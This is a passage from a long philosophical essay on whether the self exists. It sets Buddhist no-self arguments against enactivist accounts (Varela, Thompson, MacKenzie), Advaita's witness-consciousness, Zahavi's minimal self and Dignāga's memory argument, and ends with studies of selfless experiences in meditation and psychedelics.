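Selves may seem special because they are supposed to be agents, and if the events in Maria's brain are enough to raise her hand, it may seem that she did not raise it. There is still good reason to call her vote her own action. Her vote and a seizure that jerks her arm into the air both have physical causes, but the vote comes from her wish for a shed, and she would have kept her hand down if she had realized that the motion was about parking. Calling the vote her action doesn't require her to add a further push of her own.

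Selves, unlike hurricanes, are also supposed to be conscious. If experience cannot weakly emerge from unconscious matter, it must be strongly emergent or have some other source. But this is a problem about consciousness, which people who deny the self also face. Buddhists, for example, count feeling and consciousness among the aggregates. Once we accept that experiences exist, they and the body might together make up a self without producing any further powers.

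Even if the self is a weakly emergent process, we could still have an illusion about it. If it seems to Maria that she starts her actions from nothing, as a cause outside the physical chain, she is wrong about how she acts. She would be like someone who is right that there is a hurricane but wrong that a storm god drives it.

A critic in Vasubandhu's tradition could say that neither hurricanes nor selves exist, only elements in various arrangements. Some modern philosophers make a similar objection to weak emergence, asking why we should add wholes to our list of what exists if the parts already settle everything that happens. A process theorist can reply that she isn't adding anything to the parts and their arrangement, only saying that some arrangements are hurricanes and others are persons. If the critic still insists that the self is unreal, it is unreal only in the sense that hurricanes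 are, and most people take "the self is an illusion" to mean much more than that.

However, unpredictability does not make a process real. Bedau describes an untidy pattern in the Game of Life that emits six gliders in a row. Nobody could have predicted this without a simulation, but it is an accident of where the cells were. When a glider gun emits six gliders, there is a further explanation, because it would have emitted them even if someone had destroyed the first few or changed the gun into another of the same kind. A person is more like the gun, because she can lose some of her cells, replace others and still keep her promise to call her brother.

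This shows that Maria has a kind of unity that milk lacks, but it doesn't prove that she is real and milk is not, because milk also survives small changes. If someone pours half the milk into another glass, both glasses contain milk, but nobody could divide Maria into two halves that each go on living as she did. A hurricane also has some of this unity, but it is not a self. To be a self, a process must also be a subject and an agent, which depends on how it is organized, not on whether it has powers beyond those of its parts.

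## The self as a living, self-maintaining process

Hurricanes and people both persist while their material changes, but a person's body also makes most of its own parts. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela thought that selfhood begins when a living thing makes its own parts, and that even a single cell has a simple kind of identity. Thompson, who worked with him, builds his account of the human self on the same idea. In their approach, which they called *enactive*, an organism's own activity determines what matters to it in its surroundings, so it doesn't just receive information about them.

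### How a cell makes itself

A bacterium's membrane keeps the catalysts for its chemical reactions close together. If the membrane burst, they would drift apart, and the reactions would slow down or stop. The membrane wears out, and the cell repairs it with materials that those same reactions produce.

Varela and another Chilean biologist, Humberto Maturana, named this kind of organization *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-producing". Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components, where the components

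- continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
- make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

A car factory fails the first condition because it makes cars, not the machines that make cars. Reactions in an open pond may keep one another going, but they fail the second condition if they produce no boundary. A bacterium meets both conditions, even if it never reproduces, since something must already be a unit before it can copy itself.

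In 1974, Varela, Maturana and a colleague simulated a much simpler system on a computer. Particles moved at random on a grid with a few catalysts, which turned them into links. The links could join into chains, and later decayed. Some chains closed into a loop around a catalyst. Particles could pass through the loop but the catalyst could not, so it kept producing new links inside. When a link in the loop decayed, a new one could take its place. The loop thus repaired itself, although the program had no rule for loops or repairs.

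Varela wanted a more general idea that would also apply to nervous systems and immune systems. Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, explains it by imagining a scientist who draws an arrow from one process to another whenever the second can't happen without the first. A group of processes has *operational closure* if each one has an arrow coming from another member and an arrow going to another member. The group can still depend on processes outside it, as plants need sunlight although the sun doesn't need plants.

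Closure alone is too easy to achieve. On a grid like the Game of Life, for example, squares that have stopped changing may each depend on their neighbors to stay as they are. Thompson and his colleague Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore add that the processes must be *precarious*, meaning that each would stop without the rest of the network. In a bacterium, every process tends to run down, and the cell lasts only because its processes keep one another going.

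MacKenzie describes a living whole and its parts as influencing each other. Molecules interact and form a membrane, which is *local-to-global* determination. The membrane then limits where molecules can go, and so which of them meet, which is *global-to-local* determination. No single molecule could do this, because only a closed surface can keep anything in.

Thompson, whom MacKenzie quotes, makes the stronger claim that the parts don't exist before the whole and that the two "mutually specify each other". This is true of the processes in a bacterium, but less true of its molecules. The bacterium's water came from outside, and a chemist can often extract one of its enzymes and use it in a test tube.

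MacKenzie concludes that living things resist Vasubandhu's kind of analysis, which explains a whole by the natures its elements have on their own. The effects of a cell's parts don't simply add up, so we could not work out what the cell will do from what each part does alone. This is a good argument against treating a cell as a heap. But a cell may still be only weakly emergent, like a hurricane, in which case Kim's exclusion argument is equally hard to answer for a cell and for a decision.

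### Chariot, flame, colony and cell

A chariot holds together because a wheelwright fastened its parts. The parts don't keep one another in existence, so a spare wheel can last for years in a shed. When a horse pulls the chariot, its parts move together whatever anyone calls them. But people decide whether the reins count as part of the chariot, and whether it is still the same chariot after many repairs.

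A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, the melted wax rises through the wick and burns, and the burning produces more heat. Buddhists often compared a person to a flame, because a flame can last all night although nothing in it stays the same. However, MacKenzie points out that the conditions that keep a flame burning come mostly from outside. Someone has to supply the wick and the wax, and the flame can't make more of either. The flame would burn whether or not we named it, but it has no sharp edge, so we partly decide where it ends.

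Vasubandhu's line of ants only looks like a single thing, but an ant colony is more unified. The ants follow scent trails and respond to the ants they meet, and none of them directs the others. Workers feed the larvae, which grow into new workers, so the colony produces its own parts. It would replace lost workers even if nobody had a word for colonies. Still, a stray ant can survive alone for a while, and a colony has no membrane. Some ants grow fungus for food, and it is unclear whether the fungus is part of the colony or just its crop.

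A living cell produces both its working parts and the boundary around them. Varela (2001) says in *The Emergent Self* that the cell therefore doesn't need "an external agent to notice it". A biologist who chooses to study the reactions without the membrane will miss the loop between them. But *The Enactive Approach* points out that a biologist who finds the loop did not create it by choosing what to study.

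Thompson's objection to the Buddhist chariot analogy rests on this difference. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asks why anyone should expect an artifact that feels nothing to be a good model of a person. Organisms are a better model, and their unity does not depend on how we talk, because they produce and maintain themselves. He grants that some aspects of being a person are conventional. The law made Maria an adult at midnight on her eighteenth birthday, but a cut on her finger heals without any law or custom.

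A Buddhist can reply that organisms are conventional too, because everything with parts is. Thompson answers that the argument then depends on a broad and debatable claim about all composite things, and is no longer specifically about persons. He is right, but Vasubandhu would have accepted this, since he meant his claim to cover all composite things. Anyone who relies on that claim has to accept that even a bacterium is one thing only by convention.

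The Madhyamaka version of the reply is more modest. According to MacKenzie, Mādhyamikas hold that what makes something the same thing depends partly on how we divide up the world. Biology provides some support for this. When a bacterium divides in two, we can say either that it has died or that it now exists as one of the two new cells, and learning more chemistry wouldn't settle which to say. It is also unclear whether the bacteria in Maria's gut are part of her. But an antibiotic kills a bacterium whatever anyone calls it, so convention may settle some borderline questions about organisms without settling whether organisms exist.

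### Varela's virtual self

Varela did not think that self-maintenance gives anyone a central self. He described his cellular, immune and cognitive identities as his "various selves". His sense of being "me" gave him a way to interact with the world and with other people. But his "I", he said, "doesn't substantially exist", because it can't be found in any particular place. He called such a self *virtual*.

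An ant colony is MacKenzie's example. It behaves as if a central agent were running it, and other animals have to deal with it as a whole, but nobody will find that agent by searching the nest. MacKenzie thinks Varela's claim about the human self could mean two things:

- On the *weak* reading, the self is real but spread out. People go wrong only when they imagine it as a single thing in a particular place.
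- On the *strong* reading, the self is a useful fiction. Maria seems to have one point of view and to be one center of action, just as the colony seems to have someone in charge, and both appearances are false.

MacKenzie thinks Varela intended the strong reading. Varela cites findings from cognitive science as evidence against the existence of a unified point of view, and he says Dennett, who treats the self as a fiction, reached the same conclusion.

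However, some of what Varela says fits the weak reading better. In *The Emergent Self*, he applies the same reasoning to life, which he says is in the pattern of the whole cell rather than in its DNA, proteins or membrane. He certainly didn't think life was a fiction, and if life can be real without being in any particular place, so can the self.

MacKenzie rejects the strong reading, using the Madhyamaka idea that Varela himself relied on. In that school, calling something *empty* means that it has no existence or nature independent of other things. MacKenzie's argument is roughly this:

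1. Varela calls the self virtual because it depends on underlying processes and is not a thing in its own right.
2. Those processes also depend on other things, so they are just as empty as the self.
3. If emptiness made the self a fiction, it would make neurons and molecules fictions too.
4. Varela treats the underlying processes as real, so he can't call the self a fiction because it is empty.

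MacKenzie therefore describes the self as "dependently originated and empty, but nevertheless real". On this view, the self arises from causes and has no nature apart from them, but it is as real as anything else.

This argument removes one reason for calling the self a fiction, but it doesn't show that there is a self. If everything is empty, we can't use emptiness to determine which things exist. Garfield denies the self because he thinks experience and agency are too fragmented for a unified subject, so he could accept all four steps and still deny it. MacKenzie therefore needs a positive account of what the self is.

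He finds one in Candrakīrti's comparison of the self and the aggregates to fire and fuel. The Personalists used this comparison to describe what a person is, but Candrakīrti uses it to describe an activity, in which a person takes up experiences as "me" and "mine" the way a fire takes up wood. Ganeri translates the Sanskrit word for this activity as "'I'-ing". MacKenzie thinks digestion would be a better comparison than burning, because an organism turns its food into more of itself. When Maria remembers a quarrel as *hers*, the memory likewise becomes part of what she does next, perhaps by making her reluctant to call her brother.

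For MacKenzie, this activity grows out of processes whose results feed back into them. The body rebuilds what keeps it alive. In experience, people retain what has just happened and anticipate what is coming, which is how Maria hears a note as the continuation of a tune. People then describe themselves in words, and the descriptions influence how they live. Varela thought the "I" comes from language, but MacKenzie thinks it begins earlier, and cites reports that babies less than an hour old imitate faces, which would require some sense of their own bodies. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this result, so it is weak support.

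### Thompson's account of "I-making"

*Ahaṃkāra* is Sanskrit for "I-making". In Buddhist writings the term usually refers to the source of a mistake. Thompson uses it for the processes through which a living body becomes someone and comes to think of itself as someone. In *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being*, he says these processes occur at biological, psychological and social levels.

At the biological level, the body maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. In an animal, the nervous system also connects movement with perception. When Maria turns her head on the platform, the image of the train sweeps across her eyes, but she doesn't see the train as moving, because her brain takes her own movement into account. Thompson calls this pattern of activity *sensorimotor selfhood*. Garfield doubts that people have such a pattern in mind when they think of themselves as selves.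 Thompson replies that they have in mind first of all the living body as they experience it, and that this pattern is part of its structure.

At the psychological level, an organism becomes able to attend to its changing experiences and think of itself as their subject. In passages that Garfield quotes, Thompson calls such an organism a *self-designating* system. Memory and anticipation then extend the "I" into the past and future.

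What a person designates as "I" can also change. In an ordinary dream, Maria may identify only with the figure flying over a city. If she realizes that she is dreaming, she can also think of herself as the dreamer. In an out-of-body experience, a person may seem to look down at her body from the ceiling. Thompson says she feels located wherever her attention seems to come from, even if she sees her body somewhere else. The experience is not evidence that she has left her body, since electrical stimulation of the brain can produce similar experiences.

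People become selves partly through others. Maria learned her name from her family, and later learned that others can see her as selfish or kind. Thompson says that empathy and culture build an autobiographical and social self on top of the living body. A hermit would keep some of this self, because he has learned to see himself as others see him.

Thompson defends this account against what he calls *neuro-nihilism*, the view that the self is nothing but an illusion created by the brain. Neuro-nihilists argue that a self would have to be an independent thing with a personal essence, and that there is no self because neuroscientists find only processes that construct a sense of one. In a passage that Garfield quotes in *Losing Ourselves*, Thompson replies to Metzinger that many philosophers have never thought of the self as such a thing. Secular Buddhist Network's *A review of Evan Thompson’s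 ‘Why I am not a Buddhist’* praises him for rejecting the choice between an independent self and a mere illusion. A third possibility is that people develop a self over time, with the help of others, and that this self does not exist apart from experience.

Thompson is right that "not all constructions are illusions", but some do mislead. If Maria's constructed self makes her seem to exist independently of everything else, it is misleading in that respect, even if she is right to regard herself as a subject and an agent.

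Some Buddhists hold a similar view. The reviewer in Lion's Roar says the self is *like* an illusion for Buddhists but is not one. MacKenzie explains the comparison by saying that the self appears to exist on its own but doesn't. Mādhyamikas think this is true of everything, so it does not make selves any less real than trees.

### From a self-maintaining process to a self

"Self-maintaining" means only that something maintains itself. The term doesn't imply that the thing has a self, just as "self-cleaning" doesn't imply that an oven has one. Varela says explicitly that the identity he finds in all organisms is a kind of coherence, and that he doesn't mean the word psychologically. Getting from a self-maintaining process to the sort of self that people argue about takes a further argument.

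Varela's argument begins with a bacterium swimming toward a higher concentration of sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar without mentioning bacteria, but the sugar is *food* only because the bacterium can use it to stay alive. Varela says the bacterium has a perspective, from which some chemicals around it matter and others don't. Thompson calls this "bringing forth" a world. In the comments on *The Enactive Approach*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects that this sounds like idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. Thompson replies that the chemistry of sugar does not depend on the bacterium, but the sugar's significance as something to approach does.

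A thermostat also responds to some features of its surroundings and not others, but it doesn't need the room to be warm, and it won't fall apart if it fails to turn on the heating. The bacterium will die if it fails to find food, so things can be good or bad for it in a way that they can't be for the thermostat.

Even so, this is not yet a point of view like Maria's. Rain is good for moss, but that is no reason to think moss feels anything. If self-maintenance were enough for a self, Maria would contain trillions of selves, one for each living cell. A patient in an irreversible coma would also still have a self as long as her body healed wounds and digested food, even if she never had another experience. Varela might accept many cellular selves, but they would not be subjects in the sense that Thompson and Garfield disagree about.

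A self-maintaining process must have experiences to be a subject, and to be an agent it must also be able to guide its movements by what it perceives and wants. If it can think of its experiences as its own, it is a self in Thompson's fuller sense. Some animals may be subjects and agents without this ability.

The last addition need not bring back the owner that Buddhists deny. It requires someone to be there already to think of the experiences as hers, but that someone can be the living organism. A baby can feel an itch and rub her nose before she can think "my nose". When she learns to think it, she doesn't acquire an inner owner of the nose. The nose is part of her body, as branches are part of a tree, although unlike the tree she can come to know that she has it.

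She owns her experiences in a similar way. They are episodes in her life, and she can recognize them as hers. This does bring back an owner, but one that could not exist apart from what it owns.

### A person and not a self?

Garfield thinks that all this describes a person. In *Losing Ourselves*, he argues that Thompson has redefined "self" and then shown that it exists in a sense nobody denies. He points out that Thompson agrees that if "self" means an independent owner and "person" means the construction, then the self is an illusion and the person is real. Thompson doesn't consider this a concession, because he doesn't accept that "self" should be restricted to that meaning.

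Garfield also objects to Thompson's historical claim that Candrakīrti accepted a self that exists dependently. In his 2016 reply, Garfield translates a later verse about this supposed self: "since there is no such entity, it is not permanent". The verse adds that it is not impermanent either. Garfield takes Candrakīrti to be denying even a dependent self, and says that Thompson is really defending the Personalists' view.

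Other Mādhyamikas were more willing to speak of a self. MacKenzie quotes Tsongkhapa, who rejects a self with an intrinsic nature but accepts "the object of our simple, natural thought 'I am'" as conventionally real. Thompson also has little reason to worry about the charge of Personalism, since in *Sellarsian Buddhism* he speaks well of Ganeri's theory of the self, which borrows from the Personalists as well as from Hindu and Cārvāka philosophers. Garfield admits that Thompson could be right about the self even if he is wrong about Candrakīrti.

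Calling Thompson's self a "person" would not end the disagreement, because Thompson and Garfield have different views of persons. Garfield describes a person as "a loose set of conventions with no center, no unity, no persistence". A living organism has no center either, if a center is a part that controls all the others. But it has some unity, and it persists by replacing its own material. If being an organism is part of what it is to be a person, Garfield's description is wrong about unity and persistence.

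Garfield can still answer that the unity of a body is not the unity of a subject. Maria's heart and liver may work well together even when she wants both to board the train and to stay with her brother.

Having one body limits how fragmented she can be as an agent. She can't both board the train and stay on the platform, so her conflicting wishes have to affect the same decision, and she will have to live with the result. Two strangers with the same two wishes lack this practical unity. Her practical unity doesn't show that everything she experiences at one moment belongs to a single subject, because that depends on what consciousness is like as well as on how a body keeps itself alive.

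## Whether consciousness is itself a self

Suppose Maria loses everything she thinks of as herself. She forgets her name and her past, she wants nothing, and the body standing on the platform no longer feels like hers. But she still hears the train. Some philosophers would say the consciousness in which the sound appears is her true self, and that her personality had been hiding it. Others would say this consciousness is only consciousness and belongs to nobody.

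A self of this kind would not be the owner that most Buddhists deny, because it would control nothing and have no character. On the oldest version of the view, it never changes, so it would not be a process either.

### The witness in Advaita Vedānta

Śaṅkara, who lived in India in the eighth century CE, is the most influential philosopher of the Advaita Vedānta school. In *Vedânta-Sûtras with Sankara Bhâshya*, he argues that a conscious subject and its objects are as different as light and darkness, but that people constantly confuse them. He calls this *superimposition*, in which one thing seems to have the attributes of another, as mother-of-pearl can look like silver.

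According to Śaṅkara, a man who thinks "I am fat" superimposes his body on his self. If he thinks "I am deaf", he superimposes his senses, and if he thinks "I want to leave", he superimposes his mind. Even the sense of being a particular "I" comes from the mind, and people superimpose it on the self that witnesses the mind. They then believe that they act and enjoy the results, although the true self does neither.

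The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara* explains that this witness is just the witnessing, not a substance or a part of the mind that monitors the other parts. Śaṅkara thinks it is ultimately the same consciousness in everyone, and identical with *brahman*, the single reality on which the universe depends. Maria and her brother seem to have separate consciousnesses because their two minds reflect the same one, as two mirrors can reflect the same face.

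Advaitins therefore agree with Buddhists that nearly everything Maria calls "I" is not her self. *A Misconception about the Nature of Self in Hindu Philosophy* points out that people can believe in a self beyond ordinary experience and still try to eliminate every sense of "I" in how they live.

Śaṅkara believes that everything is one because the Upaniṣads teach it, and he doesn't think reasoning alone could prove it. But he does give arguments for the witness:

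- **Regress.** Nyāya philosophers hold that Maria becomes aware of her hearing through a second mental act. Śaṅkara replies that she would need a third act to be aware of the second, and so on without end. Consciousness must therefore reveal itself.
- **Change.** People know when one thought has ended and another has begun. A thought cannot observe its own beginning and end, so something else must observe them.
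- **Sleep.** Consciousness continues through waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep. A dreamless sleeper lacks only objects, like someone whose eyes are open in a pitch-dark room. Nobody can object that she has observed herself being unconscious.

A Nyāya philosopher can stop the regress by saying that Maria can hear a train without being aware that she hears it. The argument from change has the same weakness as Thanissaro's, since a later thought can register that an earlier one has ended. Maria also remembers nothing from between midnight and six, when she was asleep, but we would expect this whether she was unconscious or was conscious without being conscious of anything.

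Śaṅkara also says that nobody can deny her own consciousness, because she has to be conscious to do so. He is right, but this proves only that she is conscious while denying it. It doesn't show that the same consciousness was there yesterday, or that anyone else shares it.

### Albahari's ownerless witness

Albahari combines the witness, an idea from Advaita, with the Buddhist denial of the self. In *Witness-Consciousness*, Albahari (2009) describes the witness as an awareness that is not tied to any one sense and has its own feel. When Maria hears the train and smells its brakes, the sound is nothing like the smell, but she is aware of both. Albahari thinks people can become more mindful of this awareness, for example by meditating, but can never examine it as they would a sound. She compares it to a flashlight, which cannot shine on itself.

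Albahari uses "self" to mean a bounded owner, so she doesn't call witness-consciousness a self. She thinks people identify this awareness with their roles, thoughts and feelings, so that it seems to belong to a particular someone, and that a person who attains nirvana loses the sense of being that someone but keeps the awareness. In *Nirvana and Ownerless Consciousness*, she adds that such a person would be wrong to conclude "I am witness-consciousness", since that would be a new identity.

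Most Buddhist philosophers reject such a witness. As Siderits explains in *Buddhist Physicalism II*, the classical Indian Buddhists who believed that consciousness is ultimately real held that it lasts only a moment. The series of ownerless moments seems continuous for the same reason that a torch whirled in the dark looks like a ring of fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later Buddhists developed ideas such as a "mind-stream" and a "repository consciousness" to explain mental continuity without a self.

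Some meditators say they have seen for themselves that consciousness is momentary. The Burmese teacher Mahāsi Sayādaw, whom Albahari quotes, writes that a meditator sees each object cease, and then sees the consciousness that was noticing it cease too. Albahari argues that nobody could observe this:

1. No moment of consciousness can observe its own end, so only a later moment could notice that an earlier one has ended.
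2. The later moment could notice this only if something had changed.
3. The objects change, but the observing is always exactly alike.
4. So nobody can tell by experience whether one observer lasts or a series of identical observers replace one another.

She then adds the principle that in nirvana, first-person experience is the final authority on the mind. By this principle, consciousness is unbroken if it must seem unbroken even in nirvana.

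The four steps are a good objection to meditators who claim to have watched consciousness itself flicker. But if experience is the same whether consciousness flickers or lasts, it also isn't evidence for a lasting observer. The case for one depends entirely on Albahari's added principle, which only someone who already trusts the early Buddhist account of nirvana has much reason to accept.

Albahari has a better argument that does not depend on nirvana. She argues that an experience must appear *to* some point of view. So a stream of experiences could not have produced the point of view, because they would have had to exist before there was anything for them to appear to. She also argues that a point of view must be unified at any given time. Even to see a patch of sky, Maria must be aware of several parts of it at once.

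This shows that experiences and points of view come together, but not that a point of view is separate from experiences. The two sides of a coin also come together, and neither is a separate coin. The example of the sky also shows unity only within one experience, so it leaves open whether the sight of the sky and the ache in Maria's knee belong to one subject.

Albahari accepts that her argument covers only a very short time. A stream of consciousness could contain many points of view, each giving rise to the next, creating the impression of a single witness. To rule this out, she suggests extending the authority of first-person experience beyond nirvana. Zahavi, a Danish philosopher, argues similarly that it makes no more sense to call the felt unity of experience over time an illusion than to tell someone in pain that the pain is unreal. But pain is present when someone feels it. The claim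 that the same witness was there an hour ago is about the past, which people can be wrong about however certain they feel.

In later work, Albahari moved closer to Advaita. She describes a universal consciousness that is beyond space, time and the division between subject and object, and on which the universe depends. *Perennial Idealism* (Albahari 2019) draws on the many mystics who say they have experienced such a consciousness and even live in it permanently. Their reports are good evidence that people have experiences without any sense of space or time, but poor evidence that consciousness exists outside space and time. An experience could lack any sense of space or time and still occur in both, just as a passenger asleep on a train moves without sensing it.

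### Buddha-nature and the annihilated soul

Some Buddhists do use the word "self". Some texts of the Mahāyāna, the branch of Buddhism that became dominant in East Asia and Tibet, teach that every living being has *buddha-nature*, the potential to become a buddha. The Mahāyāna *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra* calls buddha-nature the true self and compares it to gold buried under the house of a poor woman who doesn't know she owns it.

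The same text explains the no-self doctrine with an analogy. A mother has given her sick baby medicine, and he must digest it before he drinks more milk. She smears something bitter on her breast to keep him away, and washes it off when the medicine has worked. Similarly, according to the text, the Buddha taught no-self to cure people of false ideas about the self, and could then tell them about the true one.

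Other Mahāyāna Buddhists thought this sounded too much like Hinduism. In the *Laṅkāvatāra Sūtra*, a disciple asks the Buddha how buddha-nature differs from the self that non-Buddhists believe in. The Buddha answers that he does not mean a self, and that he speaks of buddha-nature so that the idea of no-self will not frighten people away. Tibetan philosophers later took both sides. Tsongkhapa's Geluk school identified buddha-nature with the mind's lack of any independent nature, while the fourteenth-century philosopher Dölpopa described it as something permanent that really exists. Dölpopa's view is hard to distinguish from a belief in a true self, although he would deny that it is the kind of self the Buddha rejected.

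This dispute arises from early texts as well as later ones. Nizamis (2012), in *'I' without 'I am'*, argues that the early discourses treat consciousness as subjective even though they reject the thought "I am". If he is right, they allow for a first-person point of view that no one owns.

Sufi and Christian writers also speak of annihilating the self, which Sufis call *fanāʾ*, or "passing away". They usually mean that a person loses her self-will but keeps her soul, which is then free to love God. The French mystic Marguerite Porete (d. 1310), for example, described a soul so united with God that it no longer willed anything for itself.

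### The minimal self

Zahavi believes in a self that is much less than a soul and, unlike the witness, does not exist apart from experience. Suppose Maria and her brother each bite into an apple. However similar the tastes are, she lives through her own tasting in a way that she cannot live through his. Zahavi calls this feature of experience *for-me-ness*, and he thinks every experience has it, even when the person is not thinking about herself. For him, the most basic kind of self, or *minimal self*, is just this first-person character of experience.

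Garfield objects that for-me-ness is supposed to locate experiences in an inner space, and that there is no such space. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson replies that Zahavi was never talking about a location. For-me-ness is part of *how* Maria tastes the apple, not a further thing she tastes along with it.

Albahari contrasts Zahavi's view with her own by comparing experiences to beads on a string. For-me-ness is like a sheen on every bead, whereas the witness would be someone looking at the beads. She thinks Zahavi cannot describe experience by its for-me-ness alone, because an experience that seems to be *for me* must seem to be for someone. Zahavi can accept that it seems to be for someone but deny that this someone is separate from the experience.

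Alweiss (2022) objects, more basically, that for-me-ness is not something we feel. When Maria tastes the apple, she is aware of the apple, and it is true that she is the one tasting it. But she does not also have a sense of what it is like for her to taste it. If Alweiss is right, Zahavi has mistaken a fact about whose experience it is for a part of the experience.

This is hard to settle by looking inward, because for-me-ness is supposed to be present in every experience, so nobody could compare experiences with and without it. Reports of selfless experiences matter partly because they might provide that comparison.

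Strawson's subject is even thinner. In his view, every experience has a subject because there is something it is like to have it, but the subject is nothing over and above the experience. Garfield accuses him of inferring a separate subject from awareness alone. Thompson answers that Strawson denies the subject is separate, and uses the story of Butcher Ding to illustrate this. In the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, Ding carves oxen with no apparent effort. Garfield says Ding is so immersed in his work that he has no sense of self. Strawson could agree that Ding doesn't feel like a separate person facing an ox, but would add that the immersion feels like something and therefore has a subject.

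Thompson himself doubts that Ding has lost every sense of self, since Ding says he looks around with satisfaction at what he has done. However, Ding does this when he has finished, so it is weak evidence of how he felt while cutting.

Schmidt reads Zahavi as holding that being a self is the same thing as experiencing oneself in this basic way. If so, the minimal self cannot be an illusion, because seeming to have one is the same as having one. But a minimal self has no personality and need not control anything. According to Albahari, Zahavi also hesitates to say whether a person has one minimal self that lasts or a series of similar ones. A Buddhist who thinks that consciousness is momentary and aware of itself could accept nearly all of this and object only to the word "self".

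### Dignāga's argument from memory

Dignāga, an Indian Buddhist of about the fifth or sixth century, did think that consciousness is aware of itself. His argument starts from an ordinary fact about memory:

1. When Maria remembers yesterday's blue sky, she remembers *seeing* the sky as well as the sky itself.
2. People can remember only what they have experienced.
3. So Maria experienced her seeing yesterday.
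4. If she had needed a second experience to experience the first, she would have needed a third to experience the second, and so on without end.
5. So her seeing was aware of itself.

Thompson has defended a version of this argument. Garfield rejects it, partly because he says that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, rather than retrieving a stored copy. Thompson agrees, but says that an accurate memory reconstructs the past from elements of the original experience, including how it felt to see the sky.

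Garfield also says that memory differs from imagination only in what causes it. Thompson replies that a remembered sky seems to belong to the past, while an imagined one need not. This is true but helps the argument very little, because it shows that Maria takes herself to have seen the sky before, not that she was aware of her seeing at the time.

Garfield also objects that Maria may be thinking about herself now, as she remembers the sky, without having thought about herself yesterday. Thompson accepts this too. He says only that she was aware in the background of her seeing, without paying attention to it.

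Garfield's point about reconstruction is stronger than Thompson allows because, as Thompson himself mentions, people sometimes remember an event from the outside, as if they had been watching themselves. If Maria remembers a picnic this way, she "sees" her own face under the blue sky, although she did not see her face at the time. So not everything in a memory comes from the original experience, and the second premise is false unless Thompson restricts it. He could restrict it to the accurate parts of a memory, but he would then need an independent reason to think that the remembered *seeing* is one of them.

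The eighth-century Buddhist Śāntideva gave a different explanation of how people remember seeing. In his example, a rat bites a man, who feels the bite but not the poison. When he later falls ill, he remembers the bite and realizes that it poisoned him. Similarly, Maria may remember the sky and work out that she must have seen it. She need not notice doing this, just as people do not notice themselves working out how far away a tree is.

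Garfield has a regress argument of his own. He thinks that if we must be aware of every act of awareness, each act requires another. Thompson answers that self-awareness is part of each act rather than a further act. When Maria listens to a tune, for example, her sense of having just heard the earlier notes is part of hearing the tune. This is a good answer to the regress, but someone who does not already believe in self-awareness could say that Maria retains only the notes, not her hearing of them.

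Garfield also objects that Thompson uses Dignāga's argument to establish a lasting substance. Thompson answers that the stream of bodily and mental events itself retains its own past. Dignāga, a Buddhist, denied that there is a self, and his argument couldn't establish a lasting substance. Even if every step is sound, it shows only that Maria's seeing was aware of itself while it lasted.

### What people lose in selfless experiences

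People who have meditated for many years or taken psychedelic drugs sometimes say that their self disappeared. If they are right about their experience, for-me-ness may not be necessary for consciousness. But people call many different things a self, so what disappeared may not have been for-me-ness.

Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues tested this in *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation* (2024). They asked 46 long-term meditators to weaken their sense of being an embodied self while the researchers measured magnetic fields from their brains. The researchers also interviewed them in detail about the experience. Brain activity in one frequency range fell in several areas. In one of these areas, near the back of the brain's midline, most of the reduction came from a subgroup who described the most radical changes. They no longer felt that they were doing anything or that they were experiencing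 the world from a particular place.

The changes in the brain corresponded to what people said in the interviews, but not to their answers on standard questionnaires. This is some evidence that the meditators were describing a real change in their state. It is also a reason to be cautious about studies that use only questionnaires, as most large studies do.

Matthew Nour and colleagues used such a questionnaire online in *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics* (2016), where 691 people rated 1,828 experiences with psychedelics, cocaine or alcohol. Eight of the statements were about losing the ego. Scores on these eight tended to rise with the dose of psychedelics, with a correlation of 0.37, but were barely related to the dose of cocaine or alcohol. Cocaine was instead associated with an inflated ego.

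However, the eight statements include feeling at one with the universe and being less absorbed in one's own concerns. Someone could agree with both while being fully aware of who and where she is. The participants also chose to take part and recalled experiences that were sometimes long past. The study supports the claim that psychedelics weaken something people call the ego, but it does not measure for-me-ness separately.

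Metzinger has studied a kind of experience that seems to contain even less. *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) discusses meditators' reports of "pure awareness", in which they are awake and aware but have few or no thoughts and little sense of being anyone. In 2020, he and Alex Gamma surveyed meditators online, asking 92 questions about such experiences. They received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 from 57 countries were complete enough to use. The median age of this group was 52, and about three-quarters meditated regularly.

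The two researchers settled on twelve factors to describe the patterns in the answers, which together explained 44 percent of the variation. One was "emptiness and non-egoic self-awareness", meaning roughly that awareness is aware of itself without any "I". "Witness consciousness" was a separate factor, which suggests that meditators do not always experience pure awareness as an observer looking on. But most of those surveyed practiced in Buddhist traditions, which teach people how to describe such states, and nobody can tell from a questionnaire how much of the description comes from the teaching.

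Medical cases provide other examples. Albahari discusses people with *depersonalization*, who feel detached from themselves and may say that "the thoughts that cross my mind do not belong to me". Such people are usually distressed, so they still feel that the condition is happening to *them*. She also describes a patient who freezes during an epileptic seizure and then walks around with a blank face, able to respond to simple things around him but apparently without plans or wishes. Albahari takes this as evidence that awareness can occur without a feeling that it belongs to someone. But the patient remembers nothing afterwards, and he may have been moving without experiencing anything.

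| What seems to disappear | Example | What the person may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of part of the body | Some people feel that a paralyzed limb is not theirs | A sense of being someone, to whom the limb seems foreign |
| Ownership of thoughts | Depersonalization | Distress about what is happening to *her* |
| Authorship of thoughts | Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else produces their thoughts | The thoughts still appear to her and not to others |
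| The boundary between self and world | Thompson says it dissolves as people fall asleep | Images and sounds that hold her attention |
| Location and agency | The subgroup of meditators in Trautwein's study | Experience that she can describe afterwards |
| Life story, plans and wishes | The epileptic patient | Simple reactions, and perhaps some awareness |
| For-me-ness | Some reports from meditation and psychedelics | Disputed |

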